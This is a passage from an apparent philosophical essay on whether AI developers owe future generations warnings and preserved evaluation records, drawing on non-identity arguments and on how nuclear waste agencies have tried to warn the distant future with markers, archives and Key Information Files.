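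She might hesitate to reject the rule if she would not exist without it. A contractualist can answer that the rule must be justifiable to anyone who may end up living with the model's descendants. But Parfit had doubts about a related idea, that a choice can make "the child produced by the couple" worse off even when the alternative was a different child. He could find no familiar moral principle that would make this a wrong. A contractualist needs to explain why the complaint belongs to the woman herself and not just to the position she occupies.

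Impersonal views avoid these problems, but they don't give the woman a complaint of her own. The simplest impersonal view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, also implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Other impersonal views avoid it but have other problems.

Gosseries (2024), in *What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, prefers to separate justice from harm, arguing that a generation can act unjustly by leaving its successors too little, even if it harms none of them. Gheaus and Meijers (2025), in *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?*, think this separation has a serious theoretical drawback. Unruh adds that harm presumably still matters. If a company harms the man but is only unjust to the woman, the reason to protect him may be stronger,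 and someone could use that to justify giving less weight to people not yet born.

Each of these answers has problems when applied to the release. The woman has a stronger complaint if it is about something the company did, or failed to do, after she was conceived.

### A duty that is still open

Gosseries also describes a narrower argument, based on the overlap between generations. It depends on the fact that people can still fulfil or breach a duty to someone after she exists.

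Suppose a couple ought to give their child enough money to train for a job. They spend all their savings on a long journey, during which they conceive a daughter. She can't say that the journey made her worse off, because without it they would have had a different child or none. But they then have 18 years to save again. If they could easily do so and don't, that does make her worse off, because she would have been the same person if they had saved. Their duty was to provide the money by the time she needed it, and they could meet it whatever they had done before she was conceived.

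A duty to warn works much the same way. Even if the developer kept quiet in 2026, it could still warn the woman, or someone able to protect her, in 2041, in 2060 or at any other time before the system harms her in 2065. If it never does, its silence during her lifetime can make her worse off in the ordinary sense.

She can therefore accept that the release was permissible and that she would not exist without it. Once she exists, the company is in the position of the man with the hole in his rucksack, if it knows about the fault and can still reach people who could act.

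Gosseries thinks this route covers only duties to generations that overlap with those who owe them. Gheaus and Meijers believe that arguments from overlap can justify more than he allows, and they like that these arguments reduce the need for impersonal considerations. A company might overlap with more generations than a parent can, since it could in principle survive for centuries. If it closes, someone else would have to hold the records and take over the duty.

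### Deleting the records in 2050

Now suppose that the company kept the full results, and that in 2050, when the woman is ten, a manager deletes them. The deletion can't affect whether she was born. If somebody would have used the records to find the fault before 2065, the deletion makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. She can say so without relying on a threshold, a special theory of rights or impersonal value.

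The non-identity problem doesn't apply to her when we consider this decision. She would still have to show that the company owed her the records and that they would have made a difference, but the man who is now 29 would have to show the same things. The company can't use the release to excuse the deletion, just as the couple couldn't use the journey to excuse spending their daughter's money.

The problem remains for people conceived after the deletion, such as a boy born in 2060. If the company had kept the records, and they had led to a recall or a new law, his parents might never have met. The company could therefore use Parfit's argument against him, but not against her. It would be strange to conclude that the company should keep the records for her sake alone and that he would merely be lucky to benefit. Gosseries makes the same complaint about the two racial groups, and the argument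 from overlap answers it only if the records last. If they survive until 2061, when the boy is already alive, whoever deletes them then can make him worse off too.

A company might try to exploit this by deleting everything in 2035, before the woman is conceived, or by never writing the results down. In 2050 it would have nothing left to delete, but it might still be able to recover some of the results. Someone who was 30 at the time of the evaluation would be 54 and could write down what they remembered. Because the weights are public, the company could also get a copy and rerun the tests. The decision rationale, the record of why the company released the model, on what evidence and over which objections, would be much harder to reconstruct.

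For anything that can't be recovered, the woman's complaint has to be about a decision made before she was conceived, so the non-identity problem applies again. She can still give Woodward's kind of answer, which doesn't depend on whether she would have existed if the company had behaved better.

An argument about probability may also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think the verdict of "no harm done" sometimes rests on a mistake about the odds. In 2026, the chance that this particular woman would ever be born was tiny, whether or not an engineer spent an afternoon writing up an evaluation. The company had no reason to think that writing it up would make her birth less likely, and good reason to think it would make her safer if she was born. Given what the company knew at the time, failing to keep a record therefore made her prospects worse.

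This reasoning doesn't work for every case. A girl who has a child at 14 could not have had the same child ten years later, so the odds were never equal. The reasoning also looks weaker in hindsight. By 2065 the woman knows that she was born, and she can be fairly sure that if that afternoon in 2026 had gone differently, somebody else would eventually have been born instead. The argument gives the company a reason to keep records in 2026, but a complaint based on it is less secure than her complaint about the deletion in 2050.

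### If nobody is born

In the worst case, the system kills everyone in 2065, and the people who would have been born later never exist. Nobody could have warned them, and if no one has a right to be born, preventing their existence doesn't violate their rights. Oddly, a model that injured people for a thousand years would therefore leave far more future people with grounds for complaint than a model that ended humanity in a day.

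That doesn't make extinction the lesser wrong, since the number of people with complaints is a poor measure of how bad something is. The dead would also include the woman, then aged 25, and everyone else born since 2026. They were future people when the company made its decision, and it could have owed each of them a warning. If it deleted the records in 2050, people already alive then would have the same straightforward complaint as before.

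Anca Gheaus argues that duties to children who already exist can also protect later generations. Raising children is central to most people's idea of a good life, so she argues that adults owe the children around them what those children will need to raise children of their own, who will need the same in turn. Each generation of adults therefore owes it to the children alive at the time to leave enough for indefinitely many generations. Gheaus is concerned with what adults must leave behind, but her argument could plausibly extend to information about a threat to human survival. A developer that hid such a threat in 2026 would be failing the boy who was five. On this account, the unborn would be like the daughter in Ana's promise to Ben, because the duty would concern them but would not be owed to them.

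On an impersonal view that adds up wellbeing, losing the happy lives of those later people is bad in itself and gives an enormous additional reason to prevent the catastrophe. Jan Narveson held that morality favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people", so on his view those missing lives add no further reason. Even then, the deaths of everyone alive would be reason enough to issue a warning.

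Extinction changes what could count as disclosing a risk. An archive opened in 2066 can help an injured woman, but after an extinction nobody is left to open it. A developer that suspects a risk of extinction therefore has to tell people who are alive and still have time to act.

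## Why would future people be owed information as well as protection?

So far, the case for warning the woman born in 2040 has been that a warning might prevent injury. If that were the only reason to inform people, a developer would owe no information to anyone it had protected in some other way or could no longer help. The agencies that plan for buried nuclear waste also used to focus mainly on preventing injury, but they now give a second reason for informing people.

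The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019) sets two objectives for keeping information about a nuclear waste repository. The first is to stop people from digging into the waste by accident, so they need to know at least that the repository exists, where it is and that it is dangerous. The second is to let later people make informed decisions about the repository, including a decision to open it. For that they need much more information, such as an inventory of the waste, the design of the repository and an account of its risks. The agency also wants to pass on "social" information, such as where the waste came from and how people decided to bury it.

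Protecting future people can conflict with informing them. If safety were all that mattered, it might be better to let everyone forget a nuclear waste site, because a marker could attract curious people. *Intergenerational Ethical Issues and Communication Related to High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tondel and Lindahl, 2019) asks whether it would be more ethical to leave no markers or records and hope that nobody finds the waste. The NEA rejects this partly because nobody can order future people to forget something, and they might drill into the site by chance. But the agency also objects that deliberate forgetting would prevent them from making an informed decision, and that objection would hold even if forgetting were the safest policy.

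A developer could face a conflict between protecting future people and informing them. If its tests had produced detailed instructions for making a pathogen, destroying them would probably make later people safer, but less able to judge the model for themselves. Few people would insist on keeping the instructions, so the interest in staying alive can outweigh the interest in making informed decisions. But the developer could still keep a record of what it had tested, what it had concluded and why it had destroyed the instructions.

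The agency says later people's decisions matter because they should have freedom of choice. It adds that without the records, they may suffer avoidable exposures and costs, or find that the option they prefer has become impossible. It also admits that nobody can predict what they will want. Tondel and Lindahl point out that the waste contains metals and radioactive materials that might be useful to them. Somebody in 2060 might similarly want to keep using an old AI model, and would need to know which uses its developer had tested.

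Both objectives depend on the reader being able to use the information. Suppose that the woman reads the developer's full results in 2064, a year before her injury. By then the system that will hurt her runs inside so many others that nobody can remove it in time. The first objective gives no reason to tell her, but the second gives some, because she can still make decisions about her own life. A patient who learns that she has an incurable disease may still want to settle her debts or visit her brother. Other patients would rather not know, which is a reason to put the results in an archive that people can choose to open rather than send them letters. If the news couldn't change any of the woman's decisions, the second objective would give no reason to tell her either.

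### Nobody asked her

The woman might say that the company should have asked her before exposing her to the risk. It couldn't have done so in 2026. Future people can't be asked about the risks of nuclear waste either, and this is a main part of the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's case against burying it permanently in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993). Scholars developed the doctrine of informed consent mostly for medicine, after the Nuremberg trials exposed Nazi experiments on people who had not agreed to them. Its main justification is autonomy, a person's control over what happens to her. Shrader-Frechette divides consent into disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and competence. Disclosure requires at least that professionals not withhold information relevant to a decision about risk, especially about what they are unsure of.

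Informed consent requires more than a warning. A warning such as "Do not dig" leaves out how confident its writers were. A developer seeking informed consent would have to disclose doubtful results as well as clear ones, and explain them well enough for an outsider to follow.

Future people can't refuse, so no amount of disclosure now could make their consent voluntary. Shrader-Frechette gives several reasons to doubt that anyone could consent for them in the case of nuclear waste. The two or three generations that benefit from nuclear power are probably a minority of everyone the waste may affect. Even people alive at the time were often opposed, including 80 percent of Nevadans, whose state was the proposed site of the first permanent American repository. She also argues, following John Rawls, that people have to put up with unjust policies only if the burdens fall more or less evenly over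 time.

The first reason treats all of history as a single electorate, and the second assumes that people thousands of years from now will think as Nevadans did around 1990. The third is stronger, because people who enjoy the benefits of a policy are badly placed to accept its risks for those who don't. A developer that appointed itself to consent on the woman's behalf would have an even clearer conflict of interest.

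Proxies also need good information. In a confidential letter that reached the press in 1991, Allen Keesler, the president of Florida Power, described a $9 million advertising campaign to overcome Nevada's resistance to the repository, which he expected the utilities' customers to pay for. Taebi (2017), in *Ethics of radioactive waste management*, warns that people can accept a risk on incomplete information, and that public acceptance does not settle whose acceptance counts when a risk crosses generations. If people alive in 2026 are to speak for the woman, they need to see the evidence. The argument from consent therefore supports disclosing the risks to the present public for her sake, and a sealed archive would not do that.

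It is much less useful to her in 2064. Telling her about a risk she can't refuse isn't asking for her consent, just as explaining an operation after it has begun isn't asking for the patient's. She can still object to decisions that remain open, such as whether the company may go on selling the system, and she needs information to do that. For decisions that can't be reversed, the argument from consent is mainly a reason not to create risks that later people can't undo. Shrader-Frechette reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that permanent burial deprives later people of information, because nobody monitors the waste, and of choice, because under the American plan nobody could retrieve it after the first fifty years. She would rather store it for the next century where people can monitor and retrieve it. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be to keep a model on the developer's own servers,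 where the developer can withdraw it, instead of releasing its weights.

### Knowing what others cannot find out

A frontier developer also knows things that the woman can't easily discover. Shrader-Frechette observes that the public usually knows less about a risky technology than the companies and officials who promote it, and that future people will probably know even less about a repository that nobody monitors. She concludes that they need more protection. When the evidence is uncertain, she would rather regulators turned down a safe repository than approved a dangerous one. The same inequality also seems to be a reason to share the information.

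But superior knowledge alone doesn't create much of a duty. An astronomer who is the only person to know the path of a harmless asteroid can keep it to herself. When there is already some reason to tell people about a danger, knowing more about it helps settle who should tell them. The developer is the obvious candidate because it knows more about the model and built it.

This argument also suggests that the developer should first pass on whatever others can't find out for themselves. Outsiders with a copy of an open-weight model can rerun many of the tests, but they can't reconstruct an incident during training or the results for an earlier version that the company never released. If every competent engineer understands the fault by 2050, the company no longer has special knowledge of it and can probably stop warning people.

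A company that has run few tests will have little information to pass on. Under the standard from *Enright*, it couldn't use its ignorance as an excuse, but the test results would still be missing.

When the woman can't act on the results, the inequality is still there and the company could remove it by telling her, but it is harder to say what good that would do. She might well feel that the company had treated her with contempt by knowing what was going to happen to her and saying nothing. Her resentment seems reasonable, but it is about how the company behaved, and to judge that, she needs to know more than what the fault was.

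### Answering for the decision

Even someone who can't avoid a danger can ask who created it and why. International lawyers have thought most about this question in relation to atrocities. The United Nations principles against impunity, which Louis Joinet drafted in 1997 and Diane Orentlicher updated in 2005, recognise a right to know the truth about past atrocities, including the circumstances and reasons that led to them. Victims and their families have this right even when prosecution is no longer possible. The principles also give states a duty to preserve archives and other evidence of human rights violations.

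The principles show that people can have a serious claim to a record that will not rescue anyone. The same is true, on a smaller scale, after a train crash, when families usually want to know what the company knew, although nothing it tells them will bring anybody back. The principles can't simply be extended to AI developers, however, because they concern states, and releasing a faulty model is not an atrocity.

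For this purpose, the woman would need the rationale for the company's decision as well as its test results. The results show what the company could have known, but not what it did about it. Without the rationale, she couldn't distinguish a company that thought carefully about an ambiguous result from one that ignored a clear warning.

The NEA also wants later people to have the record of how a repository came to be approved, even if they leave the waste alone, because they may find it interesting to see how an earlier society dealt with the problem. People now value the memory of ancient mines in much the same way. That is a good reason to keep an archive, but historians' curiosity doesn't give them the kind of claim against the company that the woman's injury might give her.

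A future person may need a company's records to find out whether it did something wrong, so the records matter even if a company has to answer only for wrongdoing. Tondel and Lindahl wonder how people in the far future would judge their predecessors if nuclear waste harmed them, and whether they would understand that those predecessors had done their best. A developer that had done its best would have its own reasons to keep the records, since they might show that it behaved well.

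Of the four arguments, accountability gives the woman the clearest claim in 2064, and would give her the same claim in 2066, after the injury. The argument is weaker for remote generations. In 3000 there will probably be no company left to apologise or pay, and a reader of the decision rationale will be more like the historian. But if the danger has lasted that long, people will still need a warning and enough technical information to deal with it.

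### What international law asks of companies

Several international texts mention duties to future generations, but they differ in whom they bind and in what they say about information.

The Aarhus Convention, UNECE's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998), connects information and protection most directly. It has been in force since 30 October 2001, and Article 1 requires the states that have joined it to guarantee access to information, public participation and access to justice in environmental matters. These guarantees are meant to help protect the right of everyone, now and in later generations, to an environment good enough for their health and well-being. The right that Article 1 expressly gives future people is therefore a right to a decent environment, with information as a means of protecting it. In practice, the people who request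 documents will already be alive, and in this respect the convention resembles Ana's promise to Ben about his daughter.

The convention applies mainly to public authorities. National laws may require companies to supply information, but the convention doesn't make an ordinary private company answer requests from the public. It would also cover information about a data centre's pollution more readily than the results of a test of whether a model lies. The United States, where many frontier developers are based, has not joined.

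UNESCO's 1997 *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* is broader, but it isn't binding and provides no means of enforcement. Its first article makes the present generations responsible for fully safeguarding the needs and interests of present and future people. Its second calls for every effort to ensure that both enjoy "full freedom of choice" about their political, economic and social systems. Neither article mentions information, but people can't choose freely among options they don't know they have, so the second article fits well with the NEA's wish to support informed decisions. The declaration addresses the present generations as a whole, which presumably includes people who run companies.

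The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) argue that future generations are legally entitled to all human rights, including civil and political ones, because no human rights treaty limits those rights to people alive now. The document presents the principles partly as a clarification of existing law and partly as a progressive development of it. The signatories were experts, not governments, so a state that disagrees can point out that it never accepted the principles.

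One of the principles comes close to requiring disclosure. It obliges states to take reasonable steps against conduct, by public or private bodies, that may violate future people's rights. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the conduct, and the burden grows as the threat becomes larger and harder to reverse. If a court adopted this principle, a developer would have to show its evidence to somebody to meet that burden, though perhaps only to a regulator.

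In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules of international law. It also accepted that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. Advisory opinions are not themselves binding, but governments and other courts take them seriously as accounts of binding rules. A lawyer might argue by analogy that states must regulate AI developers whose models threaten later generations, but the court was considering greenhouse gases and did not make that claim.

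None of these texts directly requires a private AI developer to inform future people. At most, they give states reasons to require it. Sweden does something similar with nuclear waste. According to Tondel and Lindahl, Swedish law makes the companies that run nuclear plants pay for disposing of the waste. A company they jointly own, SKB, is responsible for the repository and is exploring ways to warn future generations. SKB expects to seal the repository in 2090, after which it will cease to exist and the government will take over its responsibility to future generations. A law on AI records would need a similar arrangement for developers that close.

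### Would a warning become an excuse?

A company that has warned people may feel free to expose them to the risk. Warnings are often cheaper than repairs, and the company can say afterwards that everyone knew about the risk. American nuclear waste policy included a similar trade, but more openly. Under the law Shrader-Frechette discusses, a state could receive millions of dollars a year for hosting a repository, but only if it gave up its right to veto the site.

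The woman has made no such bargain. On Shrader-Frechette's account, disclosure is only one part of consent, so telling her about the danger doesn't give the company permission to create it. A sign doesn't entitle the man in the wood to leave glass that he could pick up. A clear warning may also count against the company later, as proof that it foresaw the harm. This weakens the excuse, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the warning vague. A duty to inform would therefore have to specify what the company must disclose, rather than leave the wording to the company.

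A related complaint is that a warning leaves the work of dealing with a risk to people who never chose it. The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* treat "shifting the burden of responding to present crises to future generations" as a form of discrimination. The NEA has a reasonably good answer for nuclear waste. Engineers design a repository to stay safe without maintenance, so later people can act on the records but don't have to.

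That answer works less well for AI, because nobody has designed an open-weight model to become harmless when people ignore it. People who read a warning about one may well learn that they have work to do. But the release created that work, and if the company stayed silent, they would still have to do it, only without the results to start from. The company can, however, reasonably avoid passing on the cost of looking after the records by paying it in advance.

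Taebi notes that protecting future generations can burden people alive now, some more than others. Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity*, argues that discussions of nuclear waste often treat the welfare of present and future generations as conflicting when it does not. Her point seems right for most safety records, because a regulator in 2026 could use the same test results that the woman will need. It is less convincing for records that would help somebody build a weapon, since keeping them could endanger people alive now.

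A final objection is that the duty to inform is redundant. If a developer meets its duty not to endanger future people, it has nothing to warn them about, and if it doesn't, they can complain about the danger itself. One problem with this argument is that people can create dangers without doing anything wrong and still owe a warning, as the man with the hole in his rucksack does.

The other problem is that developers can wrongly believe they have complied. At Maxey Flats in Kentucky, officials of the company running a low-level waste site said that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. Shrader-Frechette recounts that it had travelled two miles beyond the site less than ten years after the site opened. She also describes how Dutch researchers compared a famous American study of reactor safety with operating records for seven kinds of equipment failure. The study had given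 a 90 percent confidence range for each failure rate, and every recorded rate fell outside its range.

Shrader-Frechette is a critic of nuclear waste policy, so she chose examples of failure. But they are enough to show that people can sincerely promise safety and be wrong by an enormous margin. Future people who have only the promise can't check it, and will learn of the mistake only when the plutonium reaches their wells.

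## How have nuclear waste planners tried to warn the future?

Engineers design deep repositories to need no maintenance. They pack the nuclear waste in metal, bury it hundreds of metres down and seal the tunnels. If the design works, people living above could forget the waste was there and come to no harm, so it isn't obvious why they would need a warning.

The main reason to warn future people is that the barriers protect them only as long as nobody breaks through. Planners try to pick sites where nobody would want to drill, but the NEA points out that repository builders themselves dig deep into ordinary rock with nothing worth mining, so others might do the same.

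The barriers could also fail by themselves. Keating and Storm (2024), in *How do we tell future generations about highly radioactive nuclear waste repositories?*, mention widely publicised concerns in Sweden about copper test canisters that corroded after a few decades. Sweden plans to leave the real canisters unmonitored, so people who found something odd in their water could suspect the repository only if they knew it existed.

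### The atomic priesthood

In 1972 the nuclear engineer Alvin Weinberg wrote that nuclear energy demanded "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to. He imagined a long-lived "priesthood" of experts to guard nuclear material. In 1981 the US Department of Energy convened the Human Interference Task Force, which reported in 1984. It was the first multidisciplinary panel to look for ways to stop people from accidentally breaking into a nuclear waste repository. One of its consultants, the linguist Thomas Sebeok, applied Weinberg's priesthood idea to buried waste.

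Sebeok wanted to surround the site with legends and rituals so that most people would avoid it out of superstition. Only an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, radiation specialists, linguists and other scholars would know the truth, and it would choose its own successors. He openly called the legend a "false trail".

A priesthood that kept people away from the waste with a legend would be a poor way to protect them for long. People who know only the legend can't tell it apart from any other superstition, and may stop believing it. The NEA notes that fear of the gods did not keep people out of the pyramids. Nobody outside the priesthood could check what its members knew, or make an informed decision about the waste. An AI developer that published reassurances but shared the evidence only with its own staff would create a similar problem.

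Sebeok also made a much better proposal, which few people remember, to divide the 10,000 years into short periods. Each message would be aimed no more than three generations ahead and include a request that its readers update it. The writers could roughly predict the language and habits of their great-grandchildren.

At 30 years to a generation, a message in a relay like this would have to survive about 110 handovers to last 10,000 years. Even if each handover had a 99 percent chance of success, the message would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting through. This is a good reason to follow Sebeok's other recommendation, to use written and oral traditions and as many other methods as possible. A warning has far better odds of reaching the woman born in 2040, because her injury comes well before the message would need its first handover.

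Interest grew after the task force reported, and a German journal asked academics how to communicate across 10,000 years. Two philosophers, Françoise Bastide and Paolo Fabbri, suggested breeding cats that would change colour near radiation. Songs and stories would teach people to move away if their cat changed colour. The article appeared only in German and was almost lost until a New York radio reporter came across the idea, which now has a documentary, a song and a range of T-shirts. The cats were never bred, but the NEA thinks Bastide and Fabbri may have achieved their aim, since many people have heard about buried waste through their idea.

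### A landscape of thorns

The next two American panels considered a particular site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository deep in the salt beds of New Mexico for waste from the country's defence programmes. There are natural resources beneath it, so people may well have a reason to drill there. Sandia National Laboratories published the panels' work for the Department of Energy. The first, in 1991, considered how people in the future might disturb the waste by accident. The second, in 1993, used those scenarios to work out how to mark the site.

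The 1993 panel wanted the site to frighten people who couldn't read anything on it. The panel's best-known design, the Landscape of Thorns, would have covered the ground with giant spikes sticking out at odd angles. *Ethical Considerations in Determining the Societal Investment in Warning Future Generations* (Van Luik, Patterson and colleagues, 2017) reproduces drawings of several others, including Menacing Earthworks and Forbidding Blocks. The panel also wrote out the message it hoped the shapes would convey, which included the line "This place is not a place of honor".

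The spikes were one part of the panel's plan, which divided the message into levels. The shape of the site, along with faces showing horror and sickness, would convey the simplest level and part of the next without words. Warnings in several languages would add what shapes and faces couldn't express. The parts would refer to one another so that somebody who found one could find the rest.

The panel also called for redundancy, so that parts of the system could decay or disappear without much damage to the message. It proposed repeating messages in many places, linking the levels and using several kinds of communication that reinforced each other. Redundancy was probably the panel's most useful contribution, and the NEA later extended it well beyond markers. But the agency suspects that the more spectacular proposals discouraged regulators and waste managers from taking the subject seriously.

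Members of the panel disagreed about what the marker was for. Van Luik, Klein and Sahd (2016), in *Ethical Considerations for Developing Repository Warning Messages to the Future*, quote one contributor who wanted a memorial to "the folly of the nuclear enterprise", partly because people tend to spare memorials. A professional artist on the panel objected that an artistic statement would only confuse the warning. The artist seems to have been right. A reader in 3000 needs to know what will happen if she drills, and an old dispute about nuclear power won't help her. If she wants to know why people created the waste, a record of the arguments on both sides would serve her better than a monument to one of them.

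### Relays and direct messages

In the same year as the thorns proposal, Jensen wrote a much less dramatic report for the Nordic countries. He distinguished two ways of sending information into the distant future. One is to pass archives and other knowledge from each set of keepers to the next. The other is to leave something, such as a monument, that people can find for themselves however much time has passed.

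Jensen thought a site might need both, but he didn't trust markers alone, because they may not last and people may misread them. He preferred to rely on people's right to information about environmental hazards. He thought restrictions near the site were unrealistic in the long run. He also recommended working internationally, since national borders will move. The NEA observes that the American planners had thought of future people mainly as potential intruders. Jensen's approach treats them as people entitled to information, which is closer to a directed duty.

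The NEA calls his two methods mediated (relayed) and non-mediated (direct) transmission. In a relay, each generation can translate the message, copy it onto a new medium and explain anything that has become obscure, but it can also introduce mistakes or lose interest and stop passing the message on. A direct message doesn't depend on anyone in between, so it could still reach people after every institution that knew about the waste had collapsed, but nobody would be there to explain it.

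Making a direct message last is easier than making sure future readers understand it. The French waste agency, Andra, supported the development of a sapphire disk that can hold large numbers of records and might survive for a million years. But Andra found that the disk raised further questions, such as which languages to use and how readers would interpret the pictures. Permanent paper lasts an estimated 600 to 1,000 years, but people can replace it with a clearer version long before then.

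Japan's tsunami stones show how a direct message and a relay can support each other. After a tsunami devastated the village of Aneyoshi in 1896, people rebuilt it in the same place. After another struck in 1933, they moved uphill and put up a stone with a warning not to build homes below it. People credit the stone with saving the village in 1960 and 2011.

Elsewhere on the coast, many people didn't know about their local stones or ignored them. According to the NEA, the stones tended to work where schools taught children about them and communities held commemorations. Some of this evidence comes from media reports, and villages that survived have a reason to credit their stones. Still, it suggests that a warning can save lives after 78 years if people keep talking about it. That is twice as long as the woman born in 2040 would need a warning to last, but it is very weak evidence about warnings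 meant to last 10,000 years.

Other schemes deliberately combine the two methods. Two identical time capsules buried at Osaka Castle in 1970 were meant to last up to 5,000 years. One was to be dug up in 2000 and every hundred years after that. Each opening gives people a chance to repair the contents and a reason to remember the other capsule.

### From frightening people to informing them

From 2011 to 2018, waste agencies, regulators, research institutes and national archives from 14 countries worked on these problems in an NEA project. They gathered more than 200 earlier publications and found that most covered either the daily running of a site or an undefined distant future. Few considered the centuries in between, when a repository would be closed but people could still be monitoring it.

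The project therefore defined its periods by what people would be doing. The short term lasts until the repository closes, which may take many decades. The medium term lasts as long as somebody keeps watch over the site afterwards, and the long term begins when that oversight ends. Nobody intends this to happen, and in the best case it never would, but direct messages are provided in case it does.

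This also changes what counts as success. No one alive now can show that a message will last 10,000 years. According to the project, people can only keep checking whether those now responsible understand why the memory matters and whether the next generation takes over the job. The same test would suit an AI developer's archive, because the archive could fail it within a few years.

The project also gave up on frightening people. Its members wanted later generations to be alert, look for more information and decide for themselves. One workshop participant called it "ludicrous" to think that people today should dictate what others do hundreds of years from now. Fear may also fail in practice, because someone who is merely afraid of a place cannot judge whether a particular borehole is dangerous, and may stop being afraid if the first one does no harm.

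The project described 35 methods, including markers, archives, land-use controls, school teaching and local history societies. It concluded that none would achieve much alone and presented them as a toolbox from which each country could choose, so it did not have to settle which combination would work best.

### Forty pages and the records behind them

A repository is likely to generate more than 10,000 records over its lifetime. Keeping them all would preserve the information, but a reader might never find the part she needed. The project developed two new documents to deal with this.

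The Key Information File is a summary of about 40 pages for non-specialists. It explains what the repository is, what it contains, how people decided to build it and where to find more information. The NEA wants copies in many places, such as town halls, libraries and the websites of international agencies, so that losing some wouldn't matter much.

The Set of Essential Records is a selection of the original records for readers who need to do something with the repository. It is detailed enough for a later expert to understand how the repository works and predict what would happen if she interfered with it. Selected archives would keep it permanently. Different people may look after the file and the records, and each set of documents should include the other's location.

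Choosing the essential records means guessing what later people will ask. The project's members started from what they would want to know about a repository somebody else had built. They thought later people might want to assess the repository's safety themselves, trace how earlier generations made decisions, or recover something, such as the waste or the copper around it. A safety assessment requires data, so a final report containing only the conclusion that the repository was safe would be almost useless for that.

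A small collection of records is cheaper to copy and to put on durable materials, but selecting the records creates a risk of bias. An agency that chose its own essential records could leave out the embarrassing ones, and future readers would have no way to notice. The NEA recommends testing the selection on outsiders such as teachers, local representatives and mining companies. They can probably tell whether a document makes sense to them, but they are less likely to notice that one is missing.

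Waste agencies have drafted Key Information Files for WIPP, for a closed surface site in northern France and for the planned Swedish repository at Forsmark. The Swedish government approved Forsmark in January 2022, and SKB, the company responsible for it, commissioned Keating and Storm to write the file. In March 2024 they were planning to publish it that year, first in English and then in Swedish and other languages, and to store it at the repository entrance and in the National Archives in Stockholm. They want it updated every ten years, which would make it a relay with much shorter stages than Sebeok had in mind. They would also like schools to teach it.

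Keating and Storm say that nobody has decided what will happen to the file after the repository closes, towards the end of this century. The Swedish government is due to take over from SKB at about that time, but unless someone decides before then, the file could be left with nobody responsible for it just as the last engineers leave the site and people come to depend on written information. Keating and Storm suggest that Sweden's nuclear waste fund could pay for looking after the file over the long term, as well as for dealing with technical problems with the waste.

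### What the law requires

The US rule 40 CFR 191.14 requires "the most permanent markers, records, and other passive institutional controls practicable" at disposal sites, to indicate where the waste is and why it is dangerous. But the Environmental Protection Agency doesn't let the operators of WIPP assume in their safety calculations that the markers will work for more than 100 years. They have to show that the repository would meet its limits even if people drilled into it repeatedly over 10,000 years.

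Requiring a warning but assuming that people will miss it prevents an operator from using a good sign to make up for a bad repository. This addresses the worry that a warning might become an excuse. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to publish a warning and to show that its model was safe enough even if nobody read it.

International law is vaguer. Article 17 of the Joint Convention, the main treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste, says the state must ensure that record-keeping, monitoring and land-use restrictions continue after a repository closes, and must intervene if something goes wrong. As the NEA complains, the convention doesn't specify who should do this work or how long active control should last. The European Union's 2011 Euratom directive requires national waste programmes to include plans for the period after closure, including "the means to be employed to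 preserve knowledge of that facility in the longer ...". Belgium and Hungary simply repeated that wording in their own laws.

The Nuclear Energy Agency compared the rules of 12 countries as of February 2018. All 12 countries required operators to keep some records, mostly to obtain or hold a licence. None required anyone to preserve the ability to understand those records, perhaps because understanding is hard to legislate for. Only Switzerland and the United States required a marker. The rules barely addressed who would take over when today's agencies disappeared.

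These duties look more like Ana's promise to Ben than like a debt to his daughter, because they exist largely for the sake of later people but a regulator enforces them against an operator. People living in the year 3000 could not object if the regulator and the operator agreed to interpret "practicable" in a way that saved money.

### Is it worth the money?

The strongest criticism of expensive markers came from Abraham Van Luik, who had worked on markers himself. He was employed by the Department of Energy office that owns WIPP, and was a leading member of the NEA project until his death in 2016. The 1993 panel had recommended "a very large investment" in marking the site, which Van Luik and colleagues called unrealistic, unethical and inequitable.

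Van Luik and colleagues argue that taxpayers would pay for the marker at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), while hardly anyone would benefit from it. WIPP meets its safety limits even if people drill into it seven or eight times in 10,000 years. They would not expect a driller who hit the waste there to die, and they think doctors could treat an exposure. Any such drillers would be few and far in the future, and may never exist, whereas people alive today face real dangers such as diseases and hurricanes. The astronomer Martin Rees, who read the 2016 paper, agreed that the warnings were a low priority. He also found it incongruous that repositories must be safe for 10,000 years when it is hard to get policymakers to plan even a few decades ahead on energy or the climate.

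In 2009 the journalist Juliet Lapidos suggested in *Slate* that leaving the site bare might be "the most elegant solution of all", since a marker would be expensive, difficult to design and likely to fail. A marker might also attract the people it was meant to keep away, a risk that had worried several waste agencies before the NEA project began.

Van Luik and colleagues reject this suggestion, partly because American regulators require a marker, but that doesn't show that the regulators are right. They also believe that people now have an ethical obligation to make "a good faith effort" to inform the future. The NEA has several objections to deliberate forgetting. One is that some waste contains the kind of material that inspectors monitor to prevent its use in weapons, which they couldn't do if the site were forgotten. A bare site might attract fewer curious visitors, but it wouldn't warn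 people drilling for oil, and the safety calculations at WIPP are mostly about them.

The argument about cost is harder to dismiss, but it depends heavily on the risk being tiny. That assumption seems reasonable for WIPP but less so for spent reactor fuel. Van Luik and colleagues themselves report a British estimate that somebody who drilled into spent fuel in hard rock during the first thousand years might receive a dose of 50 sieverts, which would probably be fatal. The British agency expected 10⁻¹⁰ boreholes per square metre per year in such rock. For a repository covering a square kilometre, that works out at one borehole every 10,000 years, or about a one-in-ten chance of one in the first thousand, though it might miss the fuel.

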